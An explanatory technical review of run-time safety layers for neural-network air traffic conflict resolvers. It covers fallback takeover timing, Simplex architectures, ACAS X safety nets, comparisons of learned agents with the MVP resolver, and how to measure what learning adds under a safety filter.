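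The US Air Force already flies a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, on F-16s. The pilot stays in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then an autopilot flies a recovery and returns control once the flight path is clear of terrain. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes a related system for mid-air collisions. Neither system contains a neural network, and the pilot is the untrusted component in both.

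### When the fallback has to take over

The guarantee depends on one condition: the switch must happen while the fallback can still succeed. Let $F$ be the set of states from which the fallback keeps the aircraft separated. At each check, the monitor may leave the network in control only if

$$s' \in F \quad \text{for every state } s' \text{ that the network's command could lead to before the next check}$$

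Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately. If the flight starts in $F$ and the model of both aircraft is right, the aircraft never leaves $F$ while the network is in control.

For a head-on encounter, the condition becomes a distance. Two drones close at 30 metres per second and must stay 50 metres apart, and the fallback needs 15 seconds to resolve the conflict. It must take over by

$$50 + 30 \times 15 = 500 \text{ metres}$$

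A cautious designer might set the trigger at 60 seconds instead, which moves the takeover out to 1,850 metres. If the network makes one decision a second, it loses 45 decisions it could safely have made. It can still make small, early course changes, but it no longer handles conflicts that arise at short notice, the most common kind in dense traffic.

The table shows the estimated downside of an early trigger in the training traffic of Ribeiro and colleagues' MVP hybrid. As before, the estimate assumes evenly spread drones that fly straight in random directions at 15 metres per second.

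| Trigger before predicted loss | Takeover distance, head-on | Time a drone spends under the fallback | Part of that time with two or more intruders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 500 m | 3% | 2% |
| 30 seconds | 950 m | 6% | 3% |
| 60 seconds | 1,850 m | 13% | 7% |

Triggering the fallback earlier gives it more time, but it then has to resolve more encounters with several intruders, which pairwise methods like MVP handle worst.

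The 15 seconds have to include every delay, because ASTM requires designers to account for the whole sequence from sensor input to the end of the recovery. The takeover distance grows to 560 metres if the manoeuvre alone takes 15 seconds, the monitor runs once a second and the switch takes another second.

A trigger based only on the predicted conflict also misses conflicts that the network is about to create. Suppose the two drones are flying in opposite directions on parallel tracks 100 metres apart. They will pass safely, so the trigger stays off however close they get. If the network turns one drone towards the other when they are 300 metres apart, they may lose separation in only about eight seconds. The monitor therefore has to test the network's next command before the drone flies it.

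*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a way to do this with a fallback that nobody has proven safe in advance. The software simulates the fallback during the flight and keeps the most recent trajectory that passed as safe. Applied to the drones, it would work as follows:

1. Predict where the drone will be after the network's next command.
2. Simulate the fallback from that point until the drones are clear of each other.
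3. If they stay separated throughout, fly the network's command and store the fallback's trajectory.
4. If they don't, fly the trajectory stored at the previous step.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that an architecture with such run-time checks is safe. In one of its case studies, neural networks control groups of F-16s and occasionally output unsafe commands, but the checks prevent collisions. This is attractive for conflict resolution because MVP has no safety proof for several intruders. However, the safety of the stored trajectory depends on how well the other traffic is predicted, so if an intruder turns, a trajectory that passed the check a second ago may no longer be safe.

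### A network on a Cessna Caravan

One learned conflict resolver has flown on a full-size aircraft, and it also relies on checking a trajectory before flying it. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) built it for a Cessna 208 Grand Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, and describe it in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*. The network steers the Caravan around one other aircraft, keeping 1,000 metres away, and then back to its route. Osipychev et al. assume that the intruder doesn't react and that both aircraft's positions and speeds are known exactly.

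The network never trained on a realistic model of the Caravan. It trained on a simplified two-dimensional one with tighter limits than the real aircraft:

| | Training model | Caravan |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed | 50 to 100 m/s | 31 to 100 m/s |
| Acceleration | −0.5 to 0.5 m/s² | −0.8 to 0.5 m/s² |
| Turn rate | up to 3 degrees per second | up to 5 degrees per second |

The simplified aircraft has no mass and starts turning instantly, unlike a Caravan. The tighter limits are meant to make up for this. If the Caravan took three seconds to roll into a turn, it would fall 9 degrees behind the plan. It could then catch up in four and a half seconds by turning at 5 degrees per second, and at 70 metres per second it would have drifted only about 40 metres off the planned path. But the model has the same top speed and maximum acceleration as the Caravan, so the Caravan has no similar reserve for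 making up lost time.

Training covered about a million encounters, or three years of simulated flight. The agent received 100 for returning to its route without coming too close to another aircraft, −10 for staying clear but missing the route, and −100 for coming too close. With these rewards, trying to return scores higher on average than safely giving up on the route as long as the chance of coming too close is below 55%. A policy trained this way therefore needs an outside check.

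Osipychev and colleagues' software builds a complete trajectory before the aircraft manoeuvres. They didn't connect the network to the aircraft's controls because the mismatch between model and aircraft made this unreliable and caused oscillations. The network outputs a command, the simplified model calculates where both aircraft will be next, and these steps repeat. The software creates a waypoint with an arrival time for every 20 seconds of simulated flight. After 19 of these, it adds a waypoint from the original route, which makes a plan of 400 seconds. It then checks the trajectory and sends it to the aircraft's existing controller. The whole process takes less than 60 milliseconds.

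A finished trajectory is much easier to check than a network, because a separate program only has to compare two sets of predicted positions. The check has to include the steps between waypoints. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 70 metres per second each get 2,800 metres closer between one waypoint and the next, so they could be 1,400 metres apart at both waypoints and still collide halfway between them. The paper gives no criteria for the check.

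In over 10,000 simulated encounters with random starting conditions, the network avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98% of the time. Osipychev and colleagues consider the 2% failure rate relatively high and conclude that the system needs a safety layer. But they found that most failures began with the aircraft so close together that the conflict was probably inevitable. A fallback limited to the same turns and speed changes could not have resolved those encounters either, because they required earlier detection, or a climb or descent.

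In four further tests, an intruder crossed from the left, crossed from the right, approached head-on or flew the same course. In each, the aircraft's controller compensated for the differences between the simplified model and the more realistic dynamics. The live demonstration was in 2021 at Grant County International Airport near Moses Lake, Washington. Osipychev and colleagues left the flight data for a separate publication, so the 98% is a simulation result.

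Their design also calls for an external monitor that tracks how far the aircraft has strayed from the planned trajectory. The monitor can request a new trajectory, or reject the network's plan and switch to a backup mode. This is the Simplex architecture in outline, but the paper doesn't describe what the backup mode would do and reports no takeovers.

A later analysis supports the use of a fallback more strongly than the simulations did. Cofer (2023) presented results for a Boeing collision avoidance network from Marabou, a program that can search whole ranges of inputs for an unwanted output. When both aircraft flew in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turned away, but with an oncoming intruder exactly at the minimum distance, Marabou found cases in which it didn't. Training simulations probably contained few such states because a well-trained agent rarely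 gets into them, but a fallback is meant to handle these states.

### Collision avoidance systems as the last layer

A certified collision avoidance system is the obvious candidate for a trusted fallback, and several recent flight tests have involved the ACAS X family. *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (Rorie and Smith, 2024) reports on NASA tests of ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters and air taxis. The tests ended in October 2023. Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna 208B around Hollister airport in California to assess ACAS Xr together with ground-based radar. According to AIN's *Reliable Completes Detect and Avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026), ACAS X in the company's system alerts remote pilots to other traffic and advises them on manoeuvres, so the advice goes to a human and not to a network.

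It is hard to find studies in which MVP, a velocity-obstacle method or a version of ACAS X overrides a learned separation policy, and there seem to be no published override rates. The design has been described more than it has been tested. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) proposes monitors based on reachability and statistics. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network steers an aircraft into formation and a run-time assurance system prevents collisions. *Tradeoffs When Considering Deep Reinforcement Learning for Contingency Management* (Alvarez, Brittain and Young, 2024) describes agents trained to divert air taxis in trouble, but leaves the interaction with systems that detect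 and avoid other traffic to future work.

Published figures exist for one kind of override, the safety net that Pagetti describes for ACAS Xu, although it protects a collision avoidance network rather than a separation policy. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built such nets for two simplified versions of ACAS X. They compared each network with its score table at every grid point and stored the points where the network was wrong. During operation, the software checks this list for the current state and uses the network only if the state isn't there. In the best designs, the network was right for at least 97% of the data, so the list covers at most 3%. These percentages are shares of grid points, not flight time, so a few of the listed points could still come up often. The combined system is nearly a thousand times smaller than the original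 table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

This trigger can't miss a known error, so it is far more dependable than a threshold on uncertainty. But a separation policy can't have this kind of safety net, because no table of correct answers exists for separation in traffic with many aircraft. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the table at the grid points, so if the table's advisory leads to a near-collision, the combined system issues the same advisory.

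A proof about the encounter itself would be stronger. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) calculated every way an encounter could develop under a network's advisories. They proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe if the aircraft's movements stayed within set bounds, but looser bounds could lead to unsafe encounters. A fallback may therefore contain a network too, if its proof covers how the aircraft will actually fly.

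A collision avoidance system also can't serve as a separation fallback, because it protects a much smaller distance. An airliner overtaking another on the same track at a 50-knot speed difference loses the 5-mile separation six minutes before it would reach the other aircraft. A system that waited until the final 30 seconds would act when they were 0.4 miles apart. It might well prevent the collision, but the aircraft would already have been too close for more than five minutes. A design meant to guarantee separation therefore needs a resolver like MVP between the network and the collision avoidance system.

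With two such layers, the designer has to decide which one takes priority. ASTM requires a priority order when one system has several fallbacks. It also allows several run-time assurance systems on one aircraft, as long as they don't compete to set the same output. A separation fallback that commands headings could therefore run alongside a collision avoidance system that commands climbs, but not alongside one that also commands turns.

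### Handing control back

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback in the traditional Simplex design keeps control permanently once it takes over. This is safe but wasteful if the danger lasts only a minute. They added a way to return control to the network, which they also retrain on the situations that caused the takeover. They tested this on a ground rover and an artificial pancreas, not on aircraft. ASTM requires the monitor to support switching back and advises designers to prevent frequent switching between network and fallback.

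Frequent switching can use up the time the fallback needs. Suppose the fallback takes control of the head-on drone at 500 metres. A second later the drone has turned far enough that the straight-line prediction shows no conflict, so the monitor returns control to the network. The network turns the drone back towards its destination, and after another second the conflict returns. The drones are now 440 metres apart, with 13 seconds left before they lose separation. The fallback needs 15, so the guarantee no longer holds at the second takeover, even though the monitor followed its rule each time.

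Keeping the fallback in control for a minimum time would reduce the switching, but the right length depends on the encounter. Applying the takeover condition to the return as well is safer, because the network then regains control only if the fallback could still succeed after the network's next command. The fallback could also keep control until the aircraft have passed their closest point of approach and the original course is free, as Hoekstra's aircraft do.

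### Two aircraft under different resolvers

Taking over one aircraft can also break its coordination with the other. Suppose the head-on drones would pass 20 metres apart, with the intruder to the ownship's right. The ownship's monitor triggers, and MVP turns it left, away from the intruder. The intruder's network still controls it and has learned to turn right in every encounter, as Ribeiro and colleagues' agent had. If the turns are equal, they cancel out, as in the earlier head-on examples, and the drones still pass 20 metres apart.

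Either resolver would have worked if both drones had used it. The problem therefore comes from switching from the network to the fallback, and testing each separately would not reveal it.

Distance and closing speed are the same for both aircraft, so two monitors that use them should trigger at nearly the same moment. Position errors and late messages can still separate the two takeovers by a second or more. A trigger based on the network's uncertainty can activate on only one aircraft, since the votes may split there while those on the other are unanimous. The aircraft could instead send each other the direction they will turn. TCAS coordinates two equipped airliners in a similar way, so that one climbs and the other descends.

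### When the fallback fails in dense traffic

The remaining problem is the hardest one for this architecture. Nagarajan and colleagues write that the fallback may perform less well than the network, but must be safe wherever the network operates. ASTM expresses this as coverage. If $D_{RF_i}$ is the set of situations that fallback $i$ can provably handle, and $D_{M_j}$ the set in which monitor $j$ provably detects trouble, the whole system covers

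$$D_{RTA} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

and designers must ensure that it operates only there. If MVP is the only fallback and its proof covers a single intruder, the network may fly only in encounters with a single intruder, however good the monitor is. Taken literally, the standard therefore rules out traffic with several intruders at once, where the network would be most useful.

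A fallback that works in light traffic may do harm in heavy traffic if that restriction is ignored. In Li and colleagues' densest simulations, aircraft using the table based on ACAS X had more near-collisions per flight hour than aircraft with no system at all. Takeovers can also cause further takeovers, because the fallback's manoeuvres can push other drones into new conflicts, each of which would trigger another monitor. With a 60-second trigger in the MVP hybrid's training traffic, about one drone in eight would be under the fallback at any moment, even without counting these further takeovers.

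A monitor that checks one pair of aircraft at a time can also hand over too late, because it can't detect a leaky corner, a state in which every pair is safe but the group is not. Simulating the fallback against all neighbours at once, as the stored-trajectory method does, would detect such a state before the aircraft entered it, provided the simulation also predicted the neighbours' own takeovers correctly.

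Adding fallbacks would increase coverage, since under the formula a situation is covered if any one of them can handle it. A drone that can hover could stop when MVP finds no solution, although the drones around it would then have to avoid it. An airliner can't stop in the air, so the system's designer would have to add a climb or descent to a level known to be free, or keep the network out of traffic that the geometric resolver can't handle.

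## What remains of the learned advantage under a safety layer

A network under a safety layer is worth training only if it achieves something that the layer and a simple rule can't achieve together. MVP requires no training and could itself serve as the layer, so a learned agent that does no better than MVP without the layer has little to offer. Three Dutch studies compared learned agents with MVP, and the results depend on traffic density and position accuracy.

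### Learned agents against MVP

Ribeiro and colleagues trained their drone agent at the middle of the three traffic densities used to test the MVP hybrid, which ranged from 288 to 863 drones, and then compared it with MVP at all three. When both methods could change only heading and speed, the agent had fewer and less severe losses of separation than MVP in the lightest traffic. The two did about equally well at the training density, and MVP prevented more losses in the densest traffic. The paper plots these losses but gives no counts, so the size of each advantage is uncertain.

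Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the good result in light traffic to preventive manoeuvres. The agent turned away from nearby drones that were not yet in conflict, and from head-on traffic that was still far away. In dense traffic, these manoeuvres require the agent to react to too many drones at once, while its inputs cover only the nearest four. The agent had slightly fewer conflicts than MVP at the highest density, so its weakness there was in resolving them.

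When altitude changes were allowed, the agent had far fewer conflicts than MVP and flew shorter routes, though its flights took slightly longer. The drones all started at the same altitude, and the agent in effect sorted them into three layers. A fixed rule that assigns drones to three altitudes might do the same.

In that study, each drone had the others' exact positions. Vlaskin and colleagues added random position errors and found that their learned models had consistently fewer losses of separation than MVP, although the size of the difference isn't in their abstract. The result is notable because MVP was the more robust geometric method in Rahman and colleagues' tests. Training with position errors made little difference, so it doesn't explain the result. The models mostly changed speed and stayed on course, which may partly explain it, since a drone that stays on course doesn't turn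 the wrong way when a position report is wrong.

MVP was safer than the learned agent in a landing task. In *Centralized Landing Flow Merging for Drones Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vlaskin, Groot and colleagues (2026) trained a single ground-based agent to guide ten drones to a common approach point from 5 to 20 nautical miles away. Every 50 seconds, the agent can turn each drone by up to 25 degrees and change its speed by up to half a knot. The agent's reward penalises time in loss of separation and, more lightly, flying in any direction other than towards the approach point. Under MVP, each drone decides for itself every ten seconds.

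In 10,000 test runs with a protected zone of 0.075 nautical miles (139 metres), both methods averaged zero losses at the reported precision. The agent had 0.015% more outliers, and the paper concludes that MVP is marginally safer. If this is a percentage of runs, the difference is one or two runs, which could be chance. The slower updates, meant to represent the delay of central control, may also have disadvantaged the agent. But the agent had trained with a protected zone twice as wide, so it had learned to leave a margin.

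The agent's runs took 25% less time than MVP's. The agent tended to speed the drones up, while MVP tended to slow them down. If the routes were equally long, the drones flew a third faster on average under the agent than under MVP. Raising the cruise speed and leaving separation to MVP might save as much time without any learning.

### Four runs in the same traffic

None of these agents flew under a safety layer, so the comparisons can't show which of their advantages would survive one. Finding out takes four runs:

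- the layer with a simple non-learned policy, such as flying straight to the destination
- the learned policy alone
- the same learned policy with the layer added only for the test
- a learned policy that trains and flies with the layer.

To measure what learning adds once a safety layer is in place, compare a network trained with the layer against a simple policy under the same layer. Most papers instead compare the combined system with the network alone, which shows what the layer adds. Comparing the network trained with the layer against one given the layer only at test time shows whether a network adapts to being corrected. A run of the network alone is also needed to show how much of a learned advantage the layer could remove.

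All four runs need the same traffic and starting positions, and each network needs several training attempts. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tried to reproduce published comparisons of safe and ordinary reinforcement learning and found that, in some, only the safe agents had easier starting conditions or carefully tuned settings. Almost all the claimed improvements disappeared once they corrected for such differences.

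### How often and how much the layer intervenes

The runs should also record two quantities. Let $\hat{a}_t$ be the command that the network proposes at decision $t$, $a_t$ the command that the aircraft flies, and $N$ the number of decisions. The override rate is the share of decisions that the layer changes, and the size of correction is the average change in those decisions:

$$\text{override rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} [\,a_t \ne \hat{a}_t\,], \qquad \text{size of correction} = \frac{\sum_t \|a_t - \hat{a}_t\|}{\sum_t [\,a_t \ne \hat{a}_t\,]}$$

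If a filter widens a left turn of 3 degrees to 8.6 degrees, for example, the correction is 5.6 degrees.

A low override rate can be misleading because most decisions are made when there is no conflict. If an airliner has one conflict an hour, makes a decision every second, and spends 30 seconds of each conflict under the layer's control, the override rate is only 0.8%, even though the layer resolves every conflict. Counting overrides per encounter avoids this problem, but a low rate still proves little if the overrides occur in the hardest encounters, where the choice of manoeuvre matters most.

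A high intervention rate is also ambiguous. The corrections may be too small to matter, or the safety layer may be doing most of the control in place of the network. *Learning When to Act* (2026) gives an example of the second case from outside aviation. In one version of a learned controller for a pendulum, the safety layer intervened on 80.6% of steps, and the system ended up behaving like a standard controller that needs no learning.

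### A thousand invented encounters

In this invented example, 1,000 encounters would each end in a loss of separation if nobody acted. The network resolves the 900 easy ones without triggering the safety layer, and the layer overrides the network in the 100 hard ones.

The baseline pairs the safety layer with a program that always flies straight to the destination, so the layer has to resolve all 1,000 encounters. Compared with this baseline, the network alone saves 2 seconds in each easy encounter and 40 seconds in each hard one, but it loses separation in five of the hard encounters, compared with one for the baseline.

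Suppose also that a network trained with the layer learns to resolve 40 of the hard encounters before the layer has to act. It resolves them by taking an earlier and wider detour, which saves 25 seconds instead of 40 seconds.

| Run (invented numbers) | Encounters with overrides | Time saved | Losses of separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer with straight-flying program | 1,000 | 0 s | 1 |
| Network alone | 0 | 5,800 s | 5 |
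| Joined only for the test | 100 | 1,800 s | 1 |
| Trained together | 60 | 2,800 s | 0.6 on average |

When the safety layer is added to the network only for the test, it overrides the network in 10% of encounters but removes 69% of the time saved. Losses of separation are the same as in the baseline, so the network adds no safety. All the remaining savings come from easy encounters, where a simple rule such as turning a little earlier might also save 2 seconds.

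Even these savings depend on the handover to the layer adding no delay. If the network leaves the aircraft in an awkward position, the layer may need longer than if it had been in control from the start. An extra 18 seconds per hard encounter would cancel the saving.

In this example, training the network together with the safety layer improves both time and safety because some hard encounters never reach the layer. Whether a network would learn this in practice has to be tested, and the result could differ between traffic patterns.

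### Which runs the eight cases include

No case in the table includes all four runs. The last column compares how much each design leaves for the network to decide.

| Case | Layer with simple policy | Network alone | Joined only for the test | Trained together | What the network decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward weights (Brittain and Wei) | no layer | yes | no layer | no layer | every advisory |
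| Fixed turns (Carvell and colleagues) | no | partly, with 37 actions instead of 5 | no | yes | each 10-degree turn and when to make it |
| Constraint and learned filter (Pang and colleagues) | no | yes | no | yes | the heading, subject to correction |
| Parameters for MVP (Ribeiro and colleagues) | yes, MVP with fixed settings | not possible | no | yes | the look-ahead time and permitted controls |
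| Corrected score table (Li and colleagues) | yes, the table alone | no | no | yes | the final ranking of six advisories |
| Reachability filter (Choi and colleagues) | no | no | yes | yes | the route and speed while the margin is large |
| Voting and dropout (Guo and colleagues) | not possible | yes | yes | no | the advisory, through its votes |
| Check and backup mode (Osipychev and colleagues) | no | yes | no | no | a complete trajectory, which a check can reject |

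Only the MVP hybrid and the corrected score table were also run without learning, and in both cases learning reduced losses of separation or near-collisions. But neither design has a layer that can overrule the network. MVP carries out the network's settings, and Li and colleagues' learned correction can override the table. In designs where a filter or fallback can overrule the network, nobody has tested that filter or fallback with a simple policy in place of the network.

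This gap matters most for the reachability filter, because its other results are encouraging. A program that steers each air taxi straight to its next waypoint, with the same filter on, would need no training. It would probably get stuck in crowds more often than the learned policy, but the experiments don't show how much more often. Pang and colleagues' storm study has the same gap.

The designs also limit what a network could contribute. A network that sets only MVP's look-ahead time and controls can't plan a route around a crowd of aircraft, however long it trains. Choi and colleagues' network can, because the filter doesn't intervene until a neighbour comes close. Osipychev and colleagues' network has even more freedom because it plans 400 seconds ahead, but the check may reject the whole plan.

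### Training with the filter on

Work outside air traffic gives a better idea of how networks adapt to a filter. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking two spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking them in three. They used four kinds of filter, two learning algorithms and several ways of treating overrides in training, and trained ten agents for each combination. They then tested each agent 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it.

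In the docking tasks, the spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target, and the filter enforces a speed limit that decreases as the craft approaches. The results below are for two-dimensional docking with a filter that switches to a backup controller at the edge of a predefined safe region. The percentages in the third column are the average number of overrides divided by the average number of steps.

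| How the network trained | Average steps, filter on | Steps with overrides | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Violations per run, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no safety penalty | 451 | 60% | 60% | 47% | 132 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 763 | 0.1% | 67% | 68% | 1.1 |
| Filter, no penalty | 349 | 69% | 85% | 83% | 155 |
| Filter, penalty for overrides | 710 | 0.2% | 88% | 89% | 1.2 |
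| Filter, learning from the corrected command | 371 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 18 |

The agents trained with the filter but no penalty docked almost as often when the filter was removed, but they broke a speed limit 155 times per run. Measuring only task success can therefore hide an agent's dependence on the filter for safety.

These agents were also fast, averaging 349 steps. A craft starting 125 metres away and flying exactly at the distance-based limit would take about 310 steps to reach the docking zone. The agents probably tried to exceed the limit while the filter held them back. If so, their high override rate was compatible with good performance as long as the filter stayed on.

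Penalizing overrides nearly eliminated them, but docking took twice as long. Choi and colleagues' drones also reached fewer waypoints with such a penalty. Rewarding a low override rate may therefore make a network less efficient as it learns to avoid corrections.

Dependence also showed up in the success rate with a different filter, which simulates the backup controller forward in time. Agents trained without a penalty docked in 92% of two-dimensional tests with this filter and 34% without it. Agents trained with a penalty docked in 73% and 46%, respectively. In three dimensions, the penalised agents did equally well with or without the filter. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to depend on the filter, and that whether they do is partly due to the random numbers used in training.

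For the pendulum, the backup controller is a one-line rule that pushes back in proportion to the tilt. Running the filter without a network would have been easy and would probably have kept the pendulum upright too. The study doesn't include this run for any task, so it can't show how much of the success under a filter required learning.

The network's dependence on the filter does no harm if the filter is never switched off, as *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out. It matters for aircraft because a filter can lose its input, for example when a neighbour stops broadcasting its position. The network then has to fly without corrections in the situations it never learned to handle.

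### When a filter need not reduce performance

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a filter need not reduce long-run performance at all. Their theorem assumes a perfect filter $\phi$. With $\mathcal{A}_{safe}(s)$ as the actions from which safety remains attainable, such a filter satisfies

$$\phi(s,a) \in \mathcal{A}_{safe}(s) \;\text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \;\text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{A}_{safe}(s)$$

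If a safety filter blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged, a policy trained to optimality with that filter, and flown with it, performs as well as the best policy that never violates safety.

The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, so the filter leaves it unchanged and the learner can still use it. The filter turns any other policy into a safe one, which can't do better than the best safe policy. The best performance achievable with the filter therefore equals the best performance among safe policies.

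In the experiments, a simulated car raced around a circle inside walls or drove to a goal past pillars. With a filter that simulated a fallback before every action, the car had no violations during training, and its final rewards matched or exceeded those of two methods without a filter. This filter works because the car can make itself safe by stopping, which an aeroplane can't do in flight.

Aircraft in dense traffic don't meet the theorem's conditions either. A perfect filter would have to recognise every state from which safety can't be guaranteed, which takes too much computation. A filter that plans for a worst-case intruder may alter the best safe policy. The theorem also assumes that the surroundings follow fixed probabilities, which isn't true while other aircraft are still learning.

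The result depends on training and flying with the same filter. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a shield added only after training changes the environment, so the agent no longer acts optimally. The paper proposes simulating retraining before each action, using a model of both the environment and the shield. For aircraft, this would also require predicting how the other aircraft's shields will act.

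### Absorbing the gain or changing the job

These findings support two opposite expectations for aircraft. The pessimistic one is that the safety layer removes the network's advantage, because it takes over in the hard encounters and leaves the network those that a simple rule could also handle. The choice of layer can make this worse. If MVP were the fallback for the agent that outperformed it under position errors, a takeover would hand control to the method with more losses of separation. The same would apply to Ribeiro and colleagues' agent in light traffic. In dense traffic, where that agent is weakest, MVP would protect it.

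This argument is limited because the comparisons with MVP cover whole flights, not the final seconds before a loss of separation. MVP could be worse overall and still resolve conflicts better once they are close.

The hope is that a network that doesn't have to handle last-second avoidance can specialise in efficiency and foresight. In a grid world with an opponent, Pranger and Könighofer's shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal because it didn't have to learn to avoid capture by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that a filter for a drifting car made fewer corrections as training went on, while the car drove more smoothly. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots that train and play with the same filter learn strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

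The air taxis' shorter travel times are the strongest evidence in aviation that a learned advantage can survive a safety layer. The filter was probably on for both policies, in which case the gain survived it. Much of that gain came from avoiding crowded areas before the filter needed to act. Unless the layer intervenes very early, the landing agent's time saving would probably survive too, because an agent that almost never loses separation should seldom need correcting.

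The outcome with a fallback depends heavily on when it takes over. Suppose an airliner agent issues an advisory every 12 seconds and detects a conflict five minutes before the loss of separation. If the fallback takes over one minute before the loss, the agent has 20 decisions to resolve the conflict with a small change. If it takes over four minutes before, the agent has only five, too few for most speed changes to take effect. Repeating the four runs with several takeover times would show how early a fallback can take over while the network still contributes.
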